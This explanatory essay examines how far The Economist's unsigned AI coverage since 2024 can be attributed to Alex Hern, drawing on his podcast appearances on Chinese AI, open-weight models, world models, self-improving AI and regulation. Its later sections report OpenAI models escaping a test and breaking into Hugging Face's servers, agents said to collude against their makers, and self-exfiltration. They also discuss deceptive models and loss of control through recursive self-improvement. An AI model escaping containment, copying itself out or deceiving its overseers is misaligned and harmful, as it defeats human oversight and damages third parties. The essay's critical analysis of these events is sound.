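# Alex Hern's AI Journalism at The Economist since 2024

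## Hern's job at The Economist and the problem of unsigned articles

Alex Hern is a technology journalist who left the Guardian in 2024 to become The Economist's AI writer. His Guardian articles carried his byline, so readers can collect them and follow his arguments from year to year. The Economist publishes nearly all of its articles without bylines, so the sources for his views since the move are mainly podcasts, filmed interviews and public events, where he speaks under his own name. The Economist has also published many unsigned articles on AI that he may or may not have worked on.

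Hern worked at the New Statesman, a British political weekly, before he joined the Guardian. Roush (2024), in *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing*, describes him as a former economics reporter whose later subjects included phone malware, privacy on social media, virtual reality, search engines and AI. He became the Guardian's UK technology editor in 2019. In May 2024 the newspaper, short of advertising and supporter revenue, opened a round of voluntary redundancies. Maher (2024), in *Guardian voluntary redundancy round ends with some prominent departures*, reported in July that the trade title Press Gazette "understands" Hern had accepted the offer. Maher's wording was less guarded for colleagues who had confirmed their acceptance. On September 3rd Roush reported that Hern was leaving after 11 years.

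Neither article named his next employer, and the month he started at The Economist remains uncertain. He had the job by May 2025, when he described himself on the social network Bluesky as "AI writer at the Economist". SXSW London, a festival that lists him as a speaker, says he covers the science and technology of AI. Other people at the paper also cover the business of AI, its politics and its effect on growth, so an unsigned article about AI is not necessarily his.

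### Why the articles carry no names

The Economist explained its reasons for leaving articles unsigned on a page about its editorial practices, archived in October 2021. Anonymity was common in the 19th century. It let writers try different voices and made a small staff look like a large one. James Wilson, the founder, wrote almost all of the first few issues himself and called himself "we". Anonymity now lets many writers speak with one voice. The paper's main stated reason is that it believes what is written matters more than who writes it.

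The Economist's editors have also given practical reasons for anonymity. Kluth (2008), then a correspondent there, collected several in *Why The Economist has no bylines*. John Micklethwait, then the editor, said the paper had stayed the same while everyone else changed, and conceded that anonymity was also a brand. His predecessor, Bill Emmott, thought bylines made journalists worry about their own stories, whereas writers without them worry about the whole paper because their reputation depends on it.

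The Economist's account of how it produces its articles matters most for reading Hern. A leader is an editorial that states the paper's opinion and usually recommends something. According to The Economist, staff debate the leaders each week in meetings open to every member of the editorial department. For a reported piece, journalists find out what has happened and explain it. They often work together, editors rewrite some pieces heavily, and researchers check the facts before publication. The paper credits the result to its "hive mind". It also separates the two kinds of article less sharply than newspapers that keep news and comment apart. It describes its ordinary stories as a blend of news and analysis that incorporates its own perspective, so a reported piece about AI can contain the paper's judgment.

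Kluth only partly accepted that the articles were collective work, which he called the weaker part of Micklethwait's answer. He said that most of his own writing over 11 years had been individual and barely edited. But a freelance contributor who replied to him said that editors usually rewrote the openings and endings of his pieces in the house style. Both accounts are personal and old, and neither concerns AI coverage. If Kluth's experience is typical, many unsigned articles are largely the work of one person, and Hern has probably written a fair number of those about AI.

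But knowing who drafted an article wouldn't tell readers whose opinion it gives. If Hern lost the argument in a Monday meeting and then wrote the leader anyway, he would be arguing for a conclusion he didn't share. A reported piece is likely to be closer to its writer's views, since the person who did the interviews has more control over what goes in, but an outsider can't measure how close.

Anonymity also prevents readers from looking up a writer's past positions and financial interests. At The Economist, the editor-in-chief instead keeps a register of journalists' interests, and the paper accepts that anonymity obliges it to be "especially beyond reproach". This is relevant to its AI coverage because in October 2021 the board of the paper's parent company included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The company's ownership rules protect the paper's editorial independence,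 and nothing suggests that Suleyman influenced its coverage.

### Where the names appear

The rule has always had exceptions. Special reports, long sets of articles on one topic, almost always have a single author, whose name appears once, in the introduction to the opening article. Retiring editors sign a farewell editorial. When Kluth was there, correspondents answered readers' letters under their own names, so a reader could learn who wrote a piece by sending a letter about it. They also chaired panels at conferences, as they still do.

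The paper's annual look at the coming year, now called The World Ahead, also prints bylines. Its editor, Tom Standage, signed *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2025* (Standage, 2024), which includes an item on whether more than $1trn of spending on AI data centres would pay off. No World Ahead article signed by Hern has come to light. Standage's item on AI is not evidence of Hern's views, although the two men now present a programme together.

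The biggest exception, which covers that programme, is audio and video, where The Economist names its journalists. It has put many more of them on screen since 2025, and in October of that year it launched Insider, a series of long video shows for subscribers. InPublishing's *The Economist announces The Economist Insider* listed a monthly edition called *Inside Tech*, presented by Standage and Hern. *How The Economist captures the young generation in the age of AI*, an account of a talk by the paper's president in May 2026, said that Insider features 10 to 15 journalists from a newsroom of 300.

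The motive is partly commercial. Tani (2026) reported in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* that the median age of a subscriber had risen from 51 to 61 since 2015, and that the paper had spent millions of pounds on Insider, including a studio. Tani also reported that staff have long complained that writing without a byline makes it harder to get on television or be hired elsewhere. In 2026 the paper began selling its audio and video as a separate, cheaper subscription. Liv Moloney, its head of video, told Digiday in *The Economist launches new audio and video tier targeting younger subscribers* that making video with anonymous people would be "absolutely bonkers". She also said that the analysis behind the shows is still a collective effort. Roush (2026) reported in *The Economist is putting writers in front of the camera* that Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief, similarly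 described the videos as a conversation between experts.

When Greg Ip, a well-known Wall Street Journal writer and blogger, joined The Economist in 2008, the economist Brad DeLong publicly wondered how a man who was "a brand" could go to a paper where the only brand is the paper's own. Hern gave up his byline too, but The Economist soon gave him a regular place on camera, which helps anyone studying his work.

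### What can count as Hern's

An unsigned article is an Economist article printed without its author's name, and it represents the paper's view. A named appearance is a podcast, filmed interview or event in which Hern is identified and either speaks for himself or questions a guest. These two categories give rise to three grades of attribution, which differ considerably in the claims they can support.

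The firmest evidence is what Hern says under his own name. In 2025 Babbage, the paper's science and technology podcast, broadcast a 37-minute episode called *Arms race: how good is Chinese AI?* The listing beside The Economist's *Preparing for AI with Mustafa Suleyman* describes it as an extended interview with Hern, so his remarks in it about Chinese models and the companies behind them can be attributed to him. The blurb's statement that China's AI industry had evolved "quite a bit" since the breakthrough of the Chinese company DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because it is publicity, whoever wrote it.

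The same caution about attributing views to Hern applies outside *The Economist*. Podmasters, which produces the politics podcast *Oh God, What Now?*, advertised a 2025 episode with Hern by asking whether AI would bring luxury or dystopia. The producers framed the question that way, and Hern may have found the choice silly.

An episode credit is even weaker evidence of Hern's own views. The episode list that accompanies The Economist's *Anatomy of an AI attack* credits him on programmes about quantum computers, air-conditioning and a drug for narcolepsy, but doesn't distinguish hosts from guests. He probably presented some of these, and a presenter asks questions to draw out other people's opinions.

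An unsigned article that Hern has publicly said he wrote is weaker evidence than speech, but still useful. Economist journalists do make such claims. One keeps a personal page, *Science journalism*, that lists unsigned work by date and type, including a leader on the Human Genome Project and a long explanatory piece on large AI models, both from April 2023. Hern is not known to have made such a list. In his Bluesky posts from May 2025, he writes about board games, the Channel tunnel and the return of good tomatoes, but does not claim any articles.

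The nearest thing to a byline is a credit in the notes to *OpenAI's alarming escape*, a 2026 Babbage episode, where The Economist invites listeners to read "Alex's exclusive conversation with Demis Hassabis about AI regulation". Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had called that July for a US-led watchdog with power to screen the most advanced models. The credit is good evidence that Hern conducted the interview, but no evidence that he agrees with Hassabis, who also gave Axios an exclusive interview about the plan.

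Most of The Economist's articles on AI are unsigned and have no known author. *Did AI write this article?* (2026), published on June 16th, is typical. It tracks the effect of AI on five fields and ran under the heading "Graphic detail" with no byline. Hern could have written it, but so could Nikita Ostrovsky, a science and technology writer who has discussed AI alongside him on Babbage, or someone else.

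Matching topics is a poor way to work out who wrote an unsigned article. The Podmasters episode promised a discussion of what would happen if AI pushed economic growth to 30% a year. The Economist has also run an unsigned feature on what would follow if AI made the world's growth explode, which Outside the Belway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* discussed as the work of The Economist, without naming a writer. This overlap is weak evidence that Hern wrote the feature, because the paper's economics writers routinely cover growth, and a podcast could ask an AI journalist about it whether or not he had written about it. One of Kluth's readers described guessing in this way which articles were Kluth's, and admitted that the guesses never counted for much without confirmation. Articles without a known author can show what The Economist has argued while Hern has been its AI writer,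 but not what he has argued himself.

### The vocabulary of his subject

A few terms recur in Hern's appearances and in the paper's coverage. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, more data or a larger model, and it can produce abilities that nobody planned. The Economist's *They can have abilities their creators did not foresee*, an unsigned article published before Hern joined, gives the example of models that learned arithmetic as a by-product of analysing patterns in text.

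An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. A system that compares trains, books one and changes the booking after a cancellation is much more of an agent than a chatbot that answers a question about train times.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, so two people who give different dates for AGI may mean different things by it. A podcast host for the World Economic Forum described AGI as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything" when introducing a debate between Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which Minton Beddoes chaired. That definition sets a much higher bar and comes close to what others call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than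 any person at nearly all intellectual tasks.

An Economist article in June 2026 covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The idea predates the companies now pursuing it. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself, and reasoned that such machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

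## Podcasts and interviews on AI models and the companies that build them

Hern spoke on Babbage about AI models and their makers at least four times between August 2025 and August 2026. In two episodes he was a guest of Alok Jha, the paper's science and technology editor, and the other two drew on interviews with the heads of AI companies. In August 2025 he also gave an hour-long interview to the politics podcast *Oh God, What Now?*. The Economist's episode notes list the subjects and guests but rarely include Hern's opinions. A listener's summary of the politics podcast includes more of what he argued.

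### How far China is behind

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that came close to the best American models on reasoning tests. Jha interviewed Hern that August about what had changed since. According to the episode list beside The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman on how to prepare for the age of AI*, the interview covered the main Chinese developers, how their models compared with Western ones, and how the contest might go now that the White House had lifted restrictions on selling "high-end chips" to China.

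Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, counting from when an American model first reached a given level to when a Chinese model matched it. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) combined seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. British government researchers found a longer lag in hacking skill. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reported in July 2026 that they judged a Chinese model released in June to be about as good as American models from four to seven months earlier, a smaller lag than the six to ten months they had observed in 2025. Developers can prepare models for well-known exams, so the hacking figures are probably the better guide to practical work.

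Similar models would not necessarily make the two countries equal, because a lab needs chips both to train a model and to run it for customers. The chip at issue in August 2025 was Nvidia's H20, which was well below the company's best and which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. In *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart*, Schneider (2025) discussed why China was talking as if it did not want the H20, and why sales of advanced memory and chipmaking equipment might matter more. A later Council on Foreign Relations conversation with Schneider was titled *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute*. With more computing power, a country can run more experiments and serve more users even if its rival's best model is just as good.

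Hern returned to the subject in early 2026 on Drum Tower, The Economist's podcast about China. The Economist's *China's DeepSeek year* lists him as the guest for a discussion of DeepSeek's influence at home and abroad. That July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 surprised Washington. Many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos model, and Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said that a match "might be around the corner". Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that the top American systems still did better on benchmarks, while Chinese labs were winning customers worldwide on price.

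### Mistral and the business of open-weight models

Cheap rivals make it hard for the leading labs to recover what they spend. An unsigned Economist article, *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, observed in July 2026 that competitors catch up with each new frontier model almost at once, and that some give their models away. That month Babbage broadcast Hern's interview with Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral AI, a French lab whose business plan includes giving models away.

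A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and charge for access. With an open-weight model, an insurer can download the weights, train the model further on its own claims files and run it on its own computers. The files stay on those computers, and no supplier can withdraw the model. If the insurer only needs to sort claims, a small model may be able to sort them with far fewer chips than a frontier model.

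The download brings in no money, so Mistral has to charge for other things, such as adapting models and supplying computing power. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Arthur Mensch* quotes him as saying that customers use closed models for "very generic workloads" such as chatbots, and come to Mistral when they want to design aircraft or find new sources of energy. He also said Mistral started buying its own chips because it expected a shortage and wanted fewer intermediaries between the chipmaker and the user.

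On Babbage, Mensch argued that the race to superintelligence would not be winner-takes-all. In its one-line summary of *How Europe can compete on AI*, The Economist describes him as arguing that models don't have to be super-intelligent or American to be useful.

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by AI researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what Europe should do. As Jahangir (2026) recounts in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, it argued in June that Europe risked economic and political irrelevance unless it competed at the frontier. Within days the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States, a step the scenario had placed in 2029. The order supports both positions, because it shows how quickly Europe could lose access to the best models and why a company might accept a weaker model that it can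 keep.

Chinese competition is a more direct threat to Mistral. A European company can also run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, with much the same protection against being cut off. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asked whether open weights would ruin the business model for everyone, and Mistral is more exposed to that than most labs. Its remaining advantages are the service it sells around its models and its European identity, which it promotes heavily. In a statement on the company's site, Mensch warned that reliance on foreign technology exposes Europe to surveillance and economic decline.

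Mistral raised €3bn in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21bn, in a round led by Samsung Electronics, a South Korean company. Mensch told Bloomberg that Mistral was "probably undervalued". That July, the economist Philippe Aghion had said in DW's *AI: Why Europe is falling behind* (2026) that better access to venture capital would help Europe catch up. The money gives Mistral time to test its plan, but it does not show that customers will keep paying for help with models they can get free.

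### World models and self-driving cars

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. It can learn from books that a dropped glass usually breaks, but it has no physical experience of dropping one. The Economist's podcast Babbage discussed this weakness in a February 2026 episode, *Can "world models" fix AI's blind spots?* The episode notes describe it as an incomplete understanding of physical reality, and list Hern alongside three people who build possible remedies.

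A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment. Its input is the present state of a scene and an action, and its output is the state that should follow:

next state = f(present state, action)

A robot with a good model of this kind can simulate ten ways of picking up a glass, discard those that break it, and carry out the best of the rest. It then observes the real result and plans again.

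The guests favoured different designs. Yann LeCun, the executive chairman of AMI Labs, has argued for years that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He wants systems to predict the important features of a scene and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. Shlomi Fruchter works at Google DeepMind, whose Project Genie generates scenes that a user can move through. Cristóbal Valenzuela runs Runway, which is best known for generating video.

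Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks, is much less inclined to see a blind spot. In The Economist's *Geoffrey Hinton*, another Babbage episode, he maintained that artificial neural networks can already think, reason and understand the world. Labs may be able to fix the remaining errors by training existing kinds of model on more pictures and video if Hinton is right, but not if LeCun is. This is the closest Hern's known appearances come to the debate about scaling. Money Talks, the paper's business podcast, covered that debate with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, but The Economist's *Dwarkesh Patel* names Mike Bird and Ethan Wu as the hosts. No Money Talks episode with Hern is known.

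In TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson*, Johnson, of World Labs, said that researchers had still not settled on a method for building world models in 2026. Some developers build explicit three-dimensional representations, others train models to generate what a camera would see, and it is hard to judge which result is better. Robot makers also disagree about training data. Joanna Stern told Science Friday that some companies have a person in a virtual-reality headset operate the robot so that it can learn from the recorded movements. Homes make this difficult because people keep moving things.

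Self-driving cars are a commercial test of the same ideas. In August 2026 Babbage featured Alex Kendall, the head of the British company Wayve, which had just received one of the first licences to operate robotaxis in London, in partnership with Uber. The episode notes list Hern as a participant and refer viewers to the full interview on *Inside Tech*, which he presents with Standage.

Developers of self-driving cars have traditionally split the job among several programs. One identifies the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a third chooses a path using rules that engineers wrote, often with the help of a very detailed map. Engineers have to keep adding rules for awkward cases, such as getting around a double-parked van. Wayve instead trains one neural network to turn camera images and other sensor data into driving decisions, and the network learns from examples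 how to handle such cases. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* says Kendall bet on this approach from the start, along with synthetic data and world models. Sequoia is an investor making the case for learned driving, so its account is hardly neutral.

According to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*, Wayve wants to license its software to any carmaker that will install it, and Nissan was the first to sign up for a production car. Wayve's method suits that plan, because software that has to work in many car models and countries is easier to sell if it does not need a new map for every city.

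Philip Ball's *Robotaxis a solution in search of a problem* gives reasons to doubt that the software will work so well in new places. Jack Stilgoe told Ball that road cultures differ as well as road rules, and that companies must solve the problems and negotiate the regulations again in each place. In Fortune (2026), Steve McNamara, who heads London's taxi drivers' association, wondered how the cars would cope with pedestrians who may legally cross almost anywhere. A learned system might learn local habits from local driving, which would answer part of Stilgoe's objection, but that would not persuade a city that has spent two decades trying to reduce traffic.

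London's first rides are a limited test. AInauten's *Wayve, Uber Bring Robotaxi Rides to London*, a summary of a Bloomberg interview with Kendall, reported that the service would begin with safety drivers. Wayve can show that its cars handle London without high-definition maps, but the service won't save on wages while it still needs those drivers.

### What investors are betting on

Hern's interview on *Oh God, What Now?* came out on August 5th 2025. Oh God, What Now?'s *The ultimate A.I. explainer* (2025) shows that Andrew Harrison and Zoë Grünewald set out to discuss 30% growth, how far off AGI was and which jobs it would destroy. *The ultimate AI explainer*, a post by an admiring listener on a forum for Mac users, gives a second-hand account of some of Hern's answers in the listener's own words.

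According to the post, Hern said that investors in AI labs are betting on models that can train their own replacements. The replacements would fix the faults of existing models, and a lab could repeat the process several times a day. This helps explain why investors would pay for frontier models that competitors soon match. Selling access to a model that is a few months ahead may never repay the cost of building it, but a lab whose models improved themselves could pull further ahead with every round. Hern was describing the investors' reasoning, and the post does not indicate that he expected them to be right.

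The bet fails if improvement slows down or rivals can copy each advance cheaply. Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 443* that frontier companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research, but that experts disagree about how far they can automate it. Mensch accepts that AI will accelerate research but rejects the idea of a runaway "singularity", which he says assumes no friction. He has a commercial interest in that view, and the larger labs have one in the opposite view.

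The listener's post gives no date from Hern for AGI. A year later, forecasters still disagreed widely about when it would arrive. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), identified the gap between tidy and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions. Researchers had tried to measure that gap by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where they dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Even colleagues who share the same evidence can disagree. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* is a debate between two of its researchers, one with perhaps the longest timelines in the organisation and the other with perhaps the shortest.

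### Jobs, agents and 30% growth

The listener reported an argument about jobs that Hern's profession illustrates. A good enough AI could do the tasks that take up 95% of a journalist's time, but most of the value may lie in the other 5%, such as noticing a throwaway remark and asking the question that leads to a scoop. It is unclear whether anyone would pay a full salary for that 5% alone.

In principle, a journalist freed from the 95% could do 20 times as much of the rest. But there are unlikely to be 20 times as many scoops, or readers with 20 times as much attention, so a newspaper might employ fewer reporters instead. The outcome depends on how much more of the human part customers want, and on training, since young reporters often learn to spot the important remark while doing the routine work.

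AI agents can also take on work that nobody was doing. Exponential View (2026), a technology newsletter, reported that a personal agent had cleared a backlog of tasks that would otherwise never have been done. That raises output without replacing anyone. Companies are more cautious with agents, which Mensch described as software "that can have surprising behaviors". He said his customers ask for ways to isolate agents and watch what they do.

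Hern's best-documented appearance on AI agents was in early 2026, when he discussed Moltbook on The Intelligence, The Economist's daily news podcast. Moltbook is a social network on which agents post messages to one another. Agents interact there in large numbers, but an agent's owner can tell it what to post, so a startling message is poor evidence of what agents do unprompted. Andrew Palmer, the paper's management columnist, hosts its main series on AI in the workplace, the third season of Boss Class.

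At the 30% annual growth rate mentioned in the *Oh God, What Now?* interview, an economy would double in a little over two and a half years and be nearly 14 times as big after ten. Exponential View reported an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity, or output per hour worked, had risen by roughly 2.7%. At that rate, productivity would take about ten years to rise by 30%.

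The economist Alex Imas accepts that AI improves performance on many individual tasks, but doubts that automation leads simply to abundance. In Empiricrafting's *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, he discussed whether AI could shrink the economy, which could happen if workers lost their wages and spent less while the owners of AI saved most of their gains. Imas also expects people to keep valuing some goods because a human made them, and AI cannot make those goods abundant in the same way.

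Physical limits are a separate difficulty, because faster software does not by itself build houses or power stations. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, two researchers who think growth could go far beyond 30%, address this in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They describe AI first directing human workers, then running machines that build more machines, and eventually manufacturing with atomic precision. They consider the case for an economy that doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources would impose. Their argument depends on robots that can do most physical work, and in 2026 robot makers still disagreed about how to train a robot to handle a family kitchen.

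## Self-improving AI, loss of control and regulation

In 2025 Hern described investors' hope that AI models would train their own replacements. The Economist's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* (2026) covered the same idea. It appeared without a byline in the science and technology section on June 7th.

The article opens with Anthropic preparing for what was likely to be one of the biggest initial public offerings in history. The Economist attributed this to programmers, who love Claude, the company's chatbot, and will pay a lot for it. Claude Code, an agent that writes software, had been on sale since February 2025, and Anthropic's own engineers were also using it to help build its successor. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that the company published in May 2026, up from "low single-digits" before Claude Code existed.

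Those figures match Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, though "published" is a loose word for what Anthropic counted. It counted code that its engineers merged into the company's codebase, whether or not outsiders ever see it. Anthropic's leaders have also given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code, but The Economist used the more cautious number.

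### How much of the work AI can do

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of self-improvement, because an engineer who asks for a function and accepts Claude's version has still decided what to build. Anthropic's paper therefore looks at longer tasks and at research, and its evidence is weaker for work closer to what a senior researcher does.

The research group METR rates models by the length of task they can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By that measure, Claude models went from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. The last increase was eightfold, or three doublings in 12 months, which fits Anthropic's estimate that the figure now doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, models would manage tasks lasting weeks in 2027. Anthropic describes these as tasks that models can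 "reliably" complete, but a footnote gives the threshold as success half the time. That is a low bar for reliability, although Anthropic adds that the trend looks the same at 80%.

Claude is strongest where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system, without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold the following April. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the 52-fold result does not mean a real training run would speed up that much.

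In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked a team of agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. This is a current problem in AI safety, because people may one day have to supervise systems cleverer than they are. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

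Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose idea was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. The second result matters as much as the first because a model working alone wouldn't know which kind of moment it was in.

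### What could slow it down

Judgement is one obstacle to full automation. Another is a piece of arithmetic known in computing as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organisation. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of a lab's work ten times faster, the lab as a whole gets only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the lab would be at most five times faster, because people would still do the remaining fifth at their old pace. Hern's example of the journalist whose value lies in 5% of the job has the same structure. Anthropic already has this problem because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Chips and electricity could also run short.

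Anthropic answers that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Good judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, but the evidence for this, the test of wrong turns, is thin.

The paper sketches three futures. Progress may stall, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. AI may do most of the work while people choose the direction and check the results, which is the future Anthropic thinks its evidence points to. Or AI may take over the whole process, and the faults of one generation could then grow in the next until people lose control. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic says this condition is demanding because a training run is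 much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that carried on in secret could take the lead.

Later reports put AI in the second of these futures. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That figure is far below Claude's share of the code, and is probably a better guide to how much of the process has passed to machines. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, said in its *Technical primer* on the subject at the end of November that people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. It thought that progress could either speed up or slow down from there.

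### The episode with Max Tegmark

Later in June, Hern, Alok Jha and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, discussed recursive self-improvement in *What happens when AI builds itself?*, an episode of The Economist's podcast Babbage. They also discussed the American order that had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

According to the programme notes, self-improving AI is "perhaps just a couple of years away" and could bring a rapid advance towards a superintelligence beyond human control. The notes don't quote Hern or Tegmark, or attribute this claim to either of them. The claim goes further than Anthropic, which gave no date and stressed that full self-improvement is not inevitable.

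Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It has since called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Tegmark is therefore a campaigner as well as an expert, whereas Hern, a journalist, has no such programme on record.

Hern is an obvious candidate for author of the June article, because the notes link to it and he was discussing its subject within a fortnight. Nothing confirms that he wrote it, however. The link doesn't name an author, which isn't evidence either way because The Economist rarely prints bylines.

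### The attack on Hugging Face

Babbage had already covered the dangers of AI in March, in the episode *AI catastrophe could be around the corner*. Hern and Jha appeared with Adam Beaumont and Jade Leung, the director and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. The episode followed a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. Its notes warn of mounting evidence that models are becoming more capable of deceit, and link to an Economist leader and a briefing, both from March 5th.

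In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it the first cyber-attack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on July 16th, a few days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

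Hern discussed the attack in two episodes of Babbage. In the first, he appeared with his colleague Nikita Ostrovsky and Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to ban the development of superintelligence. By then OpenAI had revealed that its models had also targeted other companies. The Economist's notes for the episode include the question of what the incidents will mean for regulation, but not the answers that Hern and Miotti gave.

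Miotti's campaign can use the attack to argue that if a leading lab can't contain its current models, it is unlikely to contain much stronger ones, so governments should stop it from building them. Someone who thinks the failure lay in how OpenAI ran its test would ask instead for better containment and outside inspection. Which response is right depends on whether containment can keep up as models improve, and one escape is not enough evidence to tell.

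The second episode, with Hern, Ostrovsky and Jha, followed an investigation into the attack. The Economist's notes describe hundreds of agents that "colluded against their makers". The notes also list the topic of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control.

"Colluded" suggests that the agents had a shared aim of their own. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called talk of machines going rogue the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. OpenAI had set out to test how well its models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse. Agents that pursue an assigned goal past the limits of a test are dangerous, but that doesn't mean they have turned against anyone. It is unclear from the notes whether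 Hern accepts the word "colluded".

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and biographer of Demis Hassabis, argued in *The OpenAI Shock* that the attack strengthened the case for cracking down on open-weight models. He pointed out that OpenAI was testing the two models without their usual guardrails, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails. The attack does show what a capable model may do without guardrails. But a crackdown on open weights would not have prevented it, because the models belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its best weights private and had loosened the restrictions itself.

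### Hassabis on fear and competition

Hassabis's first interview with The Economist in 2026 was filmed in the spring for *Inside Tech*, which Hern co-presents. The theme, according to its web address, was "Demis Hassabis fears AI and is building it anyway". The Economist recommended the interview to listeners of *Inside the mind of Demis Hassabis*, a Babbage episode in which Mallaby told Jha how Hassabis had been swept into a commercial and geopolitical race he never expected.

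Hassabis's own writing partly explains why he is building a technology he fears. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and compared it with the discovery of electricity or fire. He has always believed that human ingenuity can solve any problem, and is confident that it can deal with the technical risks of AI if people give themselves enough time. He doesn't think they are doing so, because companies and countries are racing each other. A lab that slowed down alone would lose its place to a rival, perhaps a less careful one. Every lab can use that reasoning to justify carrying on, so Hassabis wants somebody outside the race to set the rules.

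### An American standards body

Hern later spoke with Hassabis about regulation, the subject of that essay, which Hassabis published in July, before Hugging Face reported the attack. The Economist advertised the conversation without describing Hern's questions, so the essay is the best guide to the position Hassabis was defending.

He wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Industry would provide most of the money. Axios reported that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world.

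The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, regardless of its origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to evade its guardrails. If the tests worked well, passing them would become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the American market. The body could also co-ordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger were serious enough.

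Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year, and that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous abilities that no government could control. He called the government's treatment of Anthropic in June "a bit of a wake-up call". It had frozen the company's best models overnight, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. A company that faces that risk may well prefer a regulator with published tests.

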